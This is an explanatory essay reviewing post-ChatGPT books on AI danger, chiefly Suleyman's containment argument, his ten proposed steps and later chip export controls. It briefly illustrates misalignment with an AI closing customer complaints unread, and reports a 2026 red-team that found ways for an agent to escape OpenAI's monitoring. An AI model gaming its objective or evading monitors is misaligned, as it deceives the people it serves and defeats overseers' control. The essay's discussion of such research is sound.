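# Books on AI danger by technology executives and statesmen after ChatGPT

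## The books, their authors and the terms they need

After the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several senior technology executives and statesmen wrote books for general readers about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave* (2023). Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, spent part of his last year writing *Genesis* (2024) with Craig Mundie, a former senior executive at Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The historian Yuval Noah Harari published *Nexus* between those two books, and a handful of former regulators and political advisers wrote about the companies that build AI.

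These writers are establishment authors, meaning people who have run a technology company, held or advised high office, or have comparable standing with those who do. Researchers and campaigners had warned about AI long before them, but readers could reasonably expect establishment authors to know things that an outsider would not. Kissinger was advising presidents until his death, according to Little, Brown's announcement of *Genesis* (2024), and Suleyman was running an AI company on the day his book went on sale.

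In order of publication, the books are:

- 2 November 2021: *The Age of AI*, by Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the forerunner of the group
- 5 September 2023: *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar
- 15 October 2023: *Techlash*, by Tom Wheeler
- March 2024: *AI Needs You*, by Verity Harding
- September 2024: *Nexus*, by Harari
- 24 September 2024: *The Tech Coup*, by Marietje Schaake
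- 19 November 2024: *Genesis*, by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, with Eleanor Runde
- 2 September 2025: *How to Save the Internet*, by Nick Clegg

The books were written earlier than these dates suggest. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly reviewed *The Coming Wave* on 14 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared, so Suleyman and Bhaskar had little time to take account of it. The magazine reviewed *Nexus* on 25 July 2024 and *Genesis* on 9 August 2024, and neither can cover much that happened after that summer. Kissinger died in November 2023, so whatever he contributed to *Genesis* dates from the first year of ChatGPT or earlier.

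### The technology and its vocabulary

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts text. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and run enormous quantities of writing through it. At each point the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more likely. After enough repetitions, a model given "she put the kettle on the" assigns "stove" a high probability and "cathedral" almost none. The model also learns to translate, summarise and write computer code this way, since it can hardly continue a text on tax law well without learning some tax law. In a further round, people rate the model's replies, and the developers adjust it toward the replies that people prefer. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model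 follows, so even its makers often cannot explain why it gave one answer and not another.

Large language models existed before ChatGPT, but their users were mostly researchers and programmers. With ChatGPT, OpenAI put one on a free web page where anybody could type a question in ordinary language and get a fluent, sometimes false, answer. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had written *The Age of AI* for a public that had mostly never tried one. The publisher's current description of the book opens with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) "filling the internet with false information", which looks like a later addition.

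The books deal with two dangers that are easy to confuse, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, as when a swindler copies a young man's voice from a video clip and phones his grandmother to ask for bail money. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. For example, a shop might tell an AI system to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the system closes them all unread. Nobody involved wanted this or committed a crime, so catching criminals would not prevent it.

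Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what people intend. For the shop, this might mean scoring the system on whether customers agree that their problem is solved, then checking that it has not learned to pester them into agreeing.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats everyone only at arithmetic. A system that did taxes better than any accountant and diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor would be closer, and it would qualify if it also outperformed people at nearly all other intellectual work.

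The last term, open weights, refers to a model's trained parameters when a company publishes them, so that anyone can run and alter the model. A student can download it to a laptop, use it offline and retrain it to drop whatever refusals the company built in. The company cannot recall those copies, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can turn a customer away or withdraw a faulty version.

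By December 2026 the strongest AI systems work for long stretches on their own and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI, and the methods for aligning and monitoring it are still imperfect.

That is much further than most readers expected in 2023 or 2024, so some early criticism of the books is now out of date. The Publishers Weekly reviewer faulted *Genesis* in August 2024 for giving "short shrift to AI's well-documented limitations". Many of the limitations people listed that summer have since disappeared. The reviewer also complained that Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt offered a lot of speculation and very little evidence, and AI's progress since then does not affect that complaint.

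### The authors

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. He later moved to Google as a vice president for AI products and policy, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. He was Inflection's chief executive when *The Coming Wave* came out. His co-writer, Bhaskar, is a British publisher who had already written books on publishing and curation. Suleyman presents "the containment problem", the task of keeping control over powerful technologies, as the essential challenge of the age. He holds that containment looks impossible but is necessary. The book made the shortlist for the 2023 *Financial Times* business book award.

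Six months after publication, in March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new unit called Microsoft AI, where he has since worked on building the kind of system he warned about. In March 2026 the company handed its Copilot assistant to another executive so that he could concentrate on new models, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). In a memo that Microsoft published as part of Nadella and Suleyman's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, he told staff he had come to the company with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". By August, Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) described Ali Farhadi as the leader of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, though Suleyman remained chief executive of Microsoft AI. In November, Abhijith M B's *Really, really nervous* (2026) reported Suleyman's view that AI that improves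 AI is a dangerous capability.

Kissinger, who was national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, was 98 and chairman of his own consulting firm when *The Age of AI* appeared. Schmidt was Google's chief executive and chairman from 2001 to 2011 and its executive chairman until 2018, according to Hachette Book Group, the parent company of the book's publisher. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in AI. According to the project's tribute to Kissinger, it was inspired partly by a study group he led in the 1950s. Huttenlocher, the third author, was the first dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as V. Krishna Kumar noted in a review, and Schuyler Schouten helped with the text. The three argued that AI would change how people relate to knowledge,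 politics and their societies.

Mundie took Huttenlocher's place on *Genesis*, Runde took the assisting role, and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote a foreword. Mundie had retired from Microsoft in 2014 as chief research and strategy officer. When Little, Brown announced the book, he was running his own consultancy, advising Microsoft on quantum computing and cybersecurity, and investing in young companies, some of them in AI. Schmidt later became chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space, in March 2025, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Ex-Google CEO's Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*.

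In *Genesis*, Kissinger and his colleagues want a course "between blind faith and unjustified fear". Their most distinctive worry is that people who cannot follow how a machine reaches its conclusions may go back to accepting authority that gives no reasons.

Harari has neither run a technology company nor held office. According to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival, he was a lecturer in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem around the time of *Nexus*. He is now a research fellow at the Centre. He belongs with the others because of his audience and his access. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Yuval Noah Harari*, his books have together sold more than 50 million copies in 65 languages, and many of his readers probably came across the idea of dangerous AI through him before they heard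 it from any engineer.

In *Nexus*, Harari retells human history as a history of information and presents AI as a turning point that could bring great opportunity or make humanity obsolete. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the historical part vague and thought it odd that Harari attacks technology leaders' utopian promises but takes their dystopian predictions at face value. If that is fair, his agreement with people like Suleyman adds less support than it seems to, since he would partly be repeating their predictions.

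The former officials worry less about machines than about who owns them.

Under President Obama, Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting networks. He was a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, when he published *Techlash*. According to Publishers Weekly, he argues that lax regulation let the largest technology companies become "pseudo-governments", and he wants the kind of antitrust law and regulatory oversight that restrained the industrial monopolies of the late nineteenth century. Judging by the contents list, only one chapter is about AI.

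Schaake sat in the European Parliament for the Netherlands from 2009 to 2019 and held two policy posts at Stanford University when her book came out. She uses "tech coup" to mean the shift of power from democratic institutions to companies, and she wants elected governments to take that power back.

Harding and Clegg have both worked in government and in the technology industry. Harding was DeepMind's first global head of public policy and directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. In *AI Needs You* she argues that the people building AI cannot be the only ones to decide its future. Clegg was Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015 and later president of global affairs at Meta, the owner of Facebook. He had left that post by the time his book came out. He believes the open internet is breaking up along national lines. He accepts that Big Tech needs new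 laws, but he wants governments to reform it through global cooperation rather than by putting borders around the internet.

Many of these people know one another. Harding was Clegg's special adviser until 2013, according to Pembroke College, Oxford, where she studied. Schmidt and Harari both endorsed *The Coming Wave*. So did Reid Hoffman, who had founded Inflection with Suleyman, though the publisher identified him to readers as the co-founder of LinkedIn. Ferguson called Suleyman's book brilliant in a Bloomberg column a year before he wrote the foreword to *Genesis*. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft and now Suleyman's boss, also endorsed *Genesis*. Publishers routinely seek endorsements, and these ties don't make any argument wrong, but when these authors agree that AI is dangerous, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

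## Suleyman's argument that containment is impossible and necessary

Suleyman titled the first chapter of *The Coming Wave* "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". He means both, but he uses "containment" in more than one sense, and whether the two claims are consistent depends largely on which sense he intends.

### What he means by containment

In chapter 3, Suleyman defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", a definition his publisher reprinted in *From the Page* (2025). The ability has to cover every stage, from the first experiment to a product that millions of people already own. A government that had it could halt a line of research on contagious viruses, keep a certain drone off the market, or make a company withdraw an AI model that helped people mix poisons. Closing a technology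 down is the extreme case. Suleyman writes that containment usually means stopping a particular use, redirecting research, or keeping a technology away from people who would do harm with it.

The term "containment" comes from the Cold War strategy that George Kennan, an American diplomat, set out in 1947. In *The New Containment*, Rein summarises it as requiring the West to confront Soviet expansion anywhere. In *Containment for AI* (2024), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman proposes a program as broad as Kennan's, with laws, treaties and a change in company culture, but without an enemy. The lack of an enemy matters more in practice than he acknowledges. The West could threaten the Soviet government because it had something to lose, but nobody can deter a technology. Containing AI means restraining one's own companies, scientists and customers. As the Yale law professor Shapiro (2023)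 pointed out in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, they take up AI willingly because of the benefits they expect from it.

Suleyman's containment is broader than arms non-proliferation because it also covers those who already have a technology, including the companies that build it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments try to keep nuclear weapons from states that lack them, and they have done much less about the states that have them.

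Suleyman sees ordinary regulation as only one part of containment. He also wants safer engineering, different forms of company ownership and treaties between states. He thinks laws alone come too late, because legislators need years and the technology changes weekly. His example, according to survival8's blog summary of the chapter, *Containment must be possible (Ch13)* (2026), is the Ring doorbell, a front-door camera that changed people's expectations of privacy before regulators noticed.

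In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), published the day after the book, Suleyman names aircraft as a success for containment, thanks to "an extremely strict licensing regime". The example is strange because his book's opening chapter lists planes among the inventions that inevitably spread. Licensing authorities have kept down the number of crashes, but aircraft are still everywhere. So people can limit a technology's harm without stopping its spread, and much of the trouble with Suleyman's argument comes from switching between these two meanings of containment.

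### The historical premise

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Every general-purpose technology so far has become cheaper and spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) have four features that make them harder to hold back than earlier technologies.
3. States, companies and researchers have strong reasons to press on with them.
4. So, by default, nobody will contain them.
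5. Without containment, the outcome is catastrophe, or a dystopia of surveillance that states build to prevent catastrophe. Giving the technologies up would end badly too.
6. Therefore containment must be possible.

A general-purpose technology is one with uses across most of an economy, such as writing or electricity. Citing "one major study", Suleyman counts 24 of them in human history. Seven appeared in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. In his account, they spread because people want them, so manufacturers make more and learn to make them cheaply, which lets more people afford them. For example, Carl Benz had sold 69 cars by 1893 and 1,709 by 1900. Then Henry Ford brought out the Model T, and today the world has some two billion combustion engines.

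Authorities who tried to hold a technology back mostly failed, as the Ottomans did when they tried to ban printing in Arabic. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for the service's Air University, thought Suleyman undermined himself with this history, because he wants to rally people to containment and then shows them that it has usually failed. But Suleyman needs those failures to support his argument that the usual response, a new law and an agency to enforce it, will not be enough this time.

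A more serious weakness is how the 24 technologies were chosen. Economists call a technology general-purpose once it is used nearly everywhere. One that people dropped or restricted early never qualifies, so a list of general-purpose technologies will contain only ones that spread. A fairer sample would include supersonic airliners, which the United States barred from flying over land at supersonic speed in 1973 and which left service in 2003. This weakness matters less for AI now than when the book came out, because AI has already spread.

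In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs object to the picture of technology as a wave, which they expect professional historians to find simplistic. Unlike a tsunami, technology depends on what people decide to build and buy. In Suleyman's defence, little of his reasoning depends on the metaphor. He argues mainly from demand and falling costs, both of which come from human choices. He also denies that he is a determinist, but he writes that technology's "nature is to spread, no matter the barriers", and a reader could reasonably take this to mean that people cannot stop it.

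### Four features

Asymmetry, the first of the four, means that a few people with cheap tools can do great damage or defeat a much larger opponent. Suleyman's example is from the first days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when a Russian column some forty kilometers long was heading for Kyiv. About thirty Ukrainian soldiers rode quad bikes through the forest at night and launched improvised drones with small explosives. They knocked out a handful of vehicles at the head of the column, and the wrecks blocked everything behind them. The unit, Aerorozvidka, was a volunteer band of drone hobbyists, software engineers, management consultants and soldiers that crowdfunded much of its equipment.

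Even in Suleyman's telling, mud, cold and faltering supply lines helped stop the column, so it is hard to know how much the drones contributed. As the war went on, cheap drones spread but did not keep favoring the smaller side everywhere. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, still regards uncrewed systems as an important way for Ukraine to gain "an asymmetric edge". But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Russian state that directs and mass-produces new weapons centrally and is ahead of Ukraine in some areas. An army's drones may also depend on a network that others can cut off, as when Ukraine managed in February 2026 to restrict Russia's use of Starlink, a commercial satellite network, on its long-range drones.

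Hyper-evolution means that a technology improves faster than institutions can respond. Sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and well under $1,000 by 2022. The computing power used to train the best AI models grew by a factor of a billion in less than ten years. Suleyman also mentions that Inflection could match the language skills of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a system one twenty-fifth the size. The smaller system is the most worrying example for containment, because it suggests that many people will soon be able to afford systems that only rich companies can run today.

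Omni-use is Suleyman's extension of "dual-use", the standard term for technology with civilian and military applications. In 2020 researchers used an AI system to search 100 million molecules and found halicin, the first antibiotic discovered with machine learning. Researchers could also use such a tool to find molecules that kill people, but a government that banned the tool to prevent this would lose the antibiotics as well.

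Suleyman concedes that every technology has some degree of asymmetry and omni-use, but he regards autonomy, the capacity to operate without constant human oversight, as new. The clearest illustration is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It learned from 150,000 human games, then played millions more against copies of itself, and arrived at ideas that had not occurred to the best players in thousands of years. Its makers had not programmed those ideas and could not have predicted them.

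Much of this was still a forecast in 2023. Suleyman expected AI to match humans at many different tasks within three years, and he was close, given what AI systems can now do in software and mathematics. Those three years passed without another "AI winter", a period when progress stalls and funding falls sharply. Shapiro had faulted Suleyman for disregarding the chance of one, which would have given people time to adapt.

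Worley's complaint that Suleyman overstates the threat is harder to settle. The worst catastrophes in the book have not happened in the few years since it was published, but this doesn't refute Suleyman, who wrote that each might be unlikely and that their scale was the reason to act.

### Incentives and the dilemma

Suleyman's third premise is that although people could perhaps hold even such technologies back, too many want to advance them. Companies want profit, and he recalls the Liverpool and Manchester Railway of 1830, whose promoters expected 250 passengers a day and had 1,200 a day within a month. Researchers want to publish, and DeepMind found early on that leading scientists cared a great deal about being free to do so when they chose an employer. Suleyman adds that people are also driven by ego and by the hope of solving problems such as climate change.

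The strongest incentive is rivalry between states. China's spending on research and development was once 12 percent of America's but had reached 90 percent by 2020, and the Chinese government has a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. Suleyman argues that a government could in theory restrain its own companies and scientists, but not a foreign competitor.

Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood reviewed the book in January 2025 for *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the National Defense University in Washington. They agree with Suleyman about the containment problem but see a contradiction in his view that the nation-state is the best hope of solving it, since competition between nation-states defeats restraint. They argue that if almost anyone can eventually use an American or Chinese advance, no state can contain it alone, so they want states to give up some sovereignty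 and cooperate.

Suleyman could fairly answer that he asks for treaties too, and that he says there is no path to safety without working with one's adversaries. States are also the only bodies that can sign a treaty and send inspectors. But he doesn't give any state a reason to go first, and neither do Khooshabeh and Underwood. They say that competition follows from a choice we are free to make differently, but the same is true of most arms races, and that freedom has seldom been enough to stop them.

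Suleyman calls the next step of his argument "the dilemma". If dangerous technologies spread freely, someone will eventually cause a disaster with them, on purpose or by accident. Frightened governments may then watch everyone all the time to prevent another, and that surveillance would itself be a disaster. A large part of the book covers what happens to the state along the way. He thinks stopping development would not avoid disaster either, because populations are ageing and resources are under strain. He estimates that just keeping things as they are would probably take a two- to threefold rise in global productivity.

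Whether a catastrophe must come "sooner or later" depends on how the yearly risk changes. If it stays at 1 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as the centuries pass. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every decade as people learn to defend themselves, the total never rises above about 18 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why Worley's complaint that Suleyman neglects gradual adaptation is a good one. Suleyman does allow for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia. He thinks it narrows as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful, and his argument requires this to hold for defenses as well as weapons.

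### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman argues that well-informed people fail to act on the danger because of "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from conclusions that are too frightening. He thinks it is most common among people in secure and powerful positions.

Suleyman tells two stories about audiences resisting warnings about technology. A few years after founding DeepMind, he warned a dozen technology founders and executives in a West Coast boardroom about job losses, cyberweapons and misinformation. He ended with a still from *The Simpsons* of townspeople carrying torches and told them, "The pitchforks are coming." They said AI would create new jobs and moved on to the next presentation. The second story takes place at a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor explained that DNA synthesizers, machines that print strands of DNA to order, by then cost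 a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience squirmed and raised objections while Suleyman kept quiet, and then everyone went to dinner.

He admits that he was stuck in this state of mind himself for too long. He described himself slightly differently on 80,000 Hours, a podcast on global problems, where he said he had always felt like "the weirdo in the corner" raising the alarm.

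Pessimism aversion would explain why people ignore a sound warning, but they might also ignore a warning because it is wrong, and the concept doesn't help distinguish the two cases. The objections at the seminar were reasonable. Some people said that diseases must be difficult to create, which a biologist could check. *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, a review for the Center for Genetics and Society in Biopolitical Times, accuses Suleyman himself of badly underestimating technical difficulties. Others at the seminar suggested locking down the databases and securing the hardware. Those are containment measures, and Suleyman recommends a very similar one later in the book, screening all DNA synthesis.

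Worley said the book lacks a detailed discussion of synthetic biology. That is a little unfair, as Suleyman gives the subject a chapter covering gene editing, DNA printing and protein folding. But his most lethal scenario is biological, and to judge it, a reader needs to know how hard it is to make a working pathogen. The price of a DNA printer is only a small part of that difficulty.

### Technologies that people have held back

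Suleyman gives two different accounts of whether nuclear weapons have been contained. In the book he writes that it "was no accident" that nuclear technology "remained contained", and credits deliberate non-proliferation policy and the difficulty and cost of building a bomb. In his 2024 essay he writes that nuclear weapons "have never been truly contained". He cites the thousands of warheads that remain, near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and nuclear material that vanished from a US government employee's car in 2017. The statements are compatible if "contained" refers to spread in the book and to danger in the essay. But the bomb's limited spread is a very large exception to what Suleyman calls a "seemingly immutable law". Some eighty years after its invention, nine states have it, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

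His best answer is that a computer has countless uses and a nuclear weapon has only one, so far more people want computers. A bomb also needs scarce material and large plants. Training the strongest AI models similarly requires huge numbers of advanced chips, and Suleyman told Axios that people can keep control of AI because it depends on physical things like chips and cables. Once someone has published or stolen a finished model's weights, though, the model is about as hard to contain as a pirated film.

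Ozone-depleting chemicals fit his law less well than the bomb does, because people gave them up after they had spread. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, useful and in refrigerators all over the world by the time scientists realised that they were destroying the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and they largely did. Suleyman includes the protocol among his rare "glimmers of containment" and replies that such efforts deal only with "highly specific technologies". That is a good reply, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and people could keep their refrigerators. Nobody has a substitute for AI that does the same work without the danger, though researchers working on alignment are in a sense trying to make one.

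Prohibition seems to have worked for human cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries then outlawed cloning humans, and no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. The nearest case in the book is gene editing. In 2018 a Chinese scientist revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Shapiro, writing in 2023, knew of no similar reports since, and takes this as a sign that legal and cultural resistance will slow the most disturbing practices. Suleyman gives more credit to scientists than to the law, which he finds patchy across 106 countries. He cites a 2019 call by eighteen scientists for a moratorium.

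But restraint is easier with a technology that works badly and that few people want than with AI, which works well and which almost everyone wants. The Biopolitical Times reviewer cites reports that gene editing in human embryos causes large deletions and rearrangements of DNA. Few parents would accept that for a child, and no army or company loses much by going without embryo editing.

None of these is a general-purpose technology, so Suleyman can still say that nobody has ever stopped a general-purpose technology from spreading. But governments routinely restrict particular uses of such technologies. For example, they let anyone study chemistry while banning almost everyone from making nerve gas. The difficulty with AI is that it may not be possible to remove a system's dangerous uses and keep the useful ones.

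### From "necessary" to "possible"

Suleyman's last step doesn't follow, because containment could be necessary without being possible. The Biopolitical Times reviewer made a similar objection, writing that he dismisses the difficulties, apparently because they have to be overcome and therefore will be. The philosophers' principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, doesn't help him. Someone who doubts that we can contain AI may use the same principle to deny that we ought to.

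Suleyman can be read more charitably, as not contradicting himself. In chapter 13 he says that containment is "not possible in our current world", which leaves room for a changed world where it is possible, and his ten proposals sketch how to get there. Worley calls most of them "grandiose and largely unattainable". Mitcham and Fuchs criticize one, an "Apollo program" for AI safety, using the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Engineers could finish the moon landing, but a safety program for the whole world is much more like fighting poverty, where people disagree about the goal and the work never ends.

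Suleyman partly agrees with Mitcham and Fuchs. He writes that alignment has to be solved again every time someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI, a requirement no moon program faced, and that each of his proposals is insufficient alone. Mitcham and Fuchs also ask whether he is practicing the pessimism aversion that he warns against. But they estimate that he spends three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible, which suggests he isn't avoiding bad news. He sounds like the people in the boardroom only at the end, when he concludes that there must be a way because we need one.

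"Must be possible" could also be a bet. If p is the chance that an effort at containment succeeds, L the loss it would prevent and c the loss it would cause, the effort is worth making whenever p × L is greater than c. With a billion lives at stake, a chance of one in a thousand would save a million lives on average, so Suleyman would not need to show that success is likely. But he himself fears that governments will build a surveillance state in the name of safety, and Shapiro quotes him accepting "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders" as part of preventing proliferation. If the attempt can itself bring about the dystopia, there are enormous losses on both sides of the comparison, and it no longer shows whether the effort is worth making.

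Shapiro jokes that if AI becomes as clever as Suleyman predicts, we can wait a few years and ask ChatGPT how to contain it. This is a fair criticism of Suleyman, who expects AI to help solve climate change, but the hard part of containment is getting rivals to comply, which good advice does not achieve.

Suleyman's two claims are compatible, and most of his argument holds, if he means that stopping a technology's spread is impossible but limiting its harm is necessary. In chapter 3 he refuses to count the Montreal Protocol and similar efforts as "containment proper", because none of them stopped a whole wave of technology. By chapter 13 he is asking for "guardrails" that keep people in control when a technology threatens to do more harm than good. Aviation authorities have limited the harm from aircraft without trying to stop their spread. But investigators could learn from every crash, and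 each crash killed at most a few hundred people. Regulators guarding against an engineered pandemic would have to get it right without that practice.

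## The ten steps toward containment and what has become of them

Suleyman ends *The Coming Wave* with ten steps that are supposed to make containment possible. He asks readers to picture them as concentric circles. The few engineers who build the technology stand in the innermost circle, and each step outward brings in more people, until the last ones reach the general public. In order, the steps are:

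1. Technical safety. Researchers work out how to build systems that people can control, and companies test each system before release and fit it with a reliable off switch. This limits harm at the source, because a model that won't help design a virus turns away every customer who asks.
2. Audits. Outsiders inspect and attack the systems to find out whether the safety measures work. A company then finds it harder to release a faulty model or to exaggerate how safe it is.
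3. Choke points. Governments restrict inputs that only a few firms supply, above all advanced chips, so that development slows and regulators and defenders have time to catch up.
4. Makers. People who worry about technology go and build it. Suleyman thinks "credible critics must become practitioners", since someone on the design team can change a product before it exists.
5. Businesses. Companies adopt legal forms that commit them to a social purpose as well as to profit, which gives directors grounds for holding back a lucrative product that looks dangerous.
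6. Government. States hire engineers, build some technology themselves, license the most capable systems and tax automation to help displaced workers. A state that issues licenses can refuse one, and its own engineers can tell it when to.
7. Alliances. Countries agree on common limits by treaty, and an international body, which Suleyman calls the AI Audit Authority, watches over them. Each country then has less reason to fear that its restraint will only help a rival.
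8. Culture. Engineers tell one another about their failures, as airlines do after a crash, so that the next team doesn't repeat them.
9. Movements. The public demands all this loudly enough that politicians and companies lose something by refusing.
10. Coherence. People make the other nine fit together, so that, for example, auditors use the tests that safety researchers have developed, and a license depends on passing them.

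The list doesn't quite match the picture of circles, because choke points come third, close to the engineers, although only governments can impose them. It is also hard to tell when some of the steps are complete, since nobody can say when a culture is open enough. The fifth step was tried on a small scale at Inflection, a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose charter names a social purpose. Suleyman, its chief executive, cited such companies to Axios as evidence that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the old ones. The charter did not bind him personally, and six months later he left for Microsoft.

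Safety spending, outside audits, chip controls and treaties leave a clearer record.

### Safety spending and outside audits

Suleyman wants "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety" and a law requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Current spending is hard to determine. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned and undated wiki page, estimates the total at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, with more than half of it inside the leading AI companies. This is weak evidence, and the total includes adjusting models toward replies that people prefer, which companies would do anyway to sell the product. A law like Suleyman's would first have to define what counts as safety.

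The Apollo program cost the United States about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or close to $20 billion a year in 2020 prices. Even if AI safety spending is three times the wiki's total, it is well below Apollo's. At the page's growth rate of 35 to 50 percent a year, safety spending would take another seven to ten years to reach Apollo's level, much longer than Suleyman's three-year forecast for AI itself.

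Audits have come further. *Everyone will have their own AI soon* (Herrick, 2023) reports that in October 2023 Suleyman described "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, as the current approach to containment. At that time the companies mostly answered to themselves. Inflection and six others had voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models rigorously before release.

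By 2026 some outsiders were getting deep access. Two researchers, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Suleyman's second step worked here as he had hoped, but it depended on a company letting the researchers in.

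The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when Suleyman was writing, has since become law. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but lets the developers do much of the testing themselves. No inspectorate of the kind Suleyman wanted exists yet. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg, called on the United States to create one. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants it to screen the most advanced models and to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers mount. His proposal, made nearly three years after Suleyman's book, is close to the book's steps two and seven.

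### How a chip rule buys time

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for months. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. A government with power over any of the three can slow down AI developers in other countries. A developer without enough chips has to train a smaller model, take longer to train the same one, or use worse chips and pay more for electricity.

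Suleyman wanted to use this power to make anyone using Nvidia's chips accept at least the promises that the seven companies had made at the White House. Just before the book came out, he called the chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint" (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*). He also told Axios that the same thinking could apply at home, to limit who builds the most powerful AI.

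The United States has mainly used the choke point to hold back China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how, in October 2022, the Biden administration barred Nvidia and its competitors from selling China their best AI chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the first version of the rules relied too heavily on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could evade by understating the speed or making it adjustable after sale. Officials also underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips.

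In 2026 Washington first loosened the controls and then tightened them. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of certain advanced chips to China and began deciding case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register include limiting shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers receive and requiring buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users. These conditions protect American supply and control who uses the chips, but they do not make buyers promise to test their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that allowing sales of one such chip, the H200, would help China develop better frontier models.

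Chinese companies could still legally rent restricted chips over the internet if a non-Chinese company owned them and kept them outside China. In January, as the trade lawyer Wise (2026) noted, the House of Representatives passed a bill against this, the Remote Access Security Act, but it was still pending in early December.

BIS acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for chips they know will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,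 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also scrapped the Biden administration's control on exports of model weights, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

A rule like this delays a developer less when the field is moving faster. Suppose that a developer's useful computing power, counting both extra chips and better methods, grows fourfold a year, and that its models' abilities depend only on this computing power. If a rule halves the developer's computing power, it reaches each level of ability half a year late. In general, the delay in years is log(1/f) ÷ log(g), where f is the fraction of computing power that the rule leaves and g is the yearly growth factor. With tenfold growth, the same halving delays the developer by less than four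 months.

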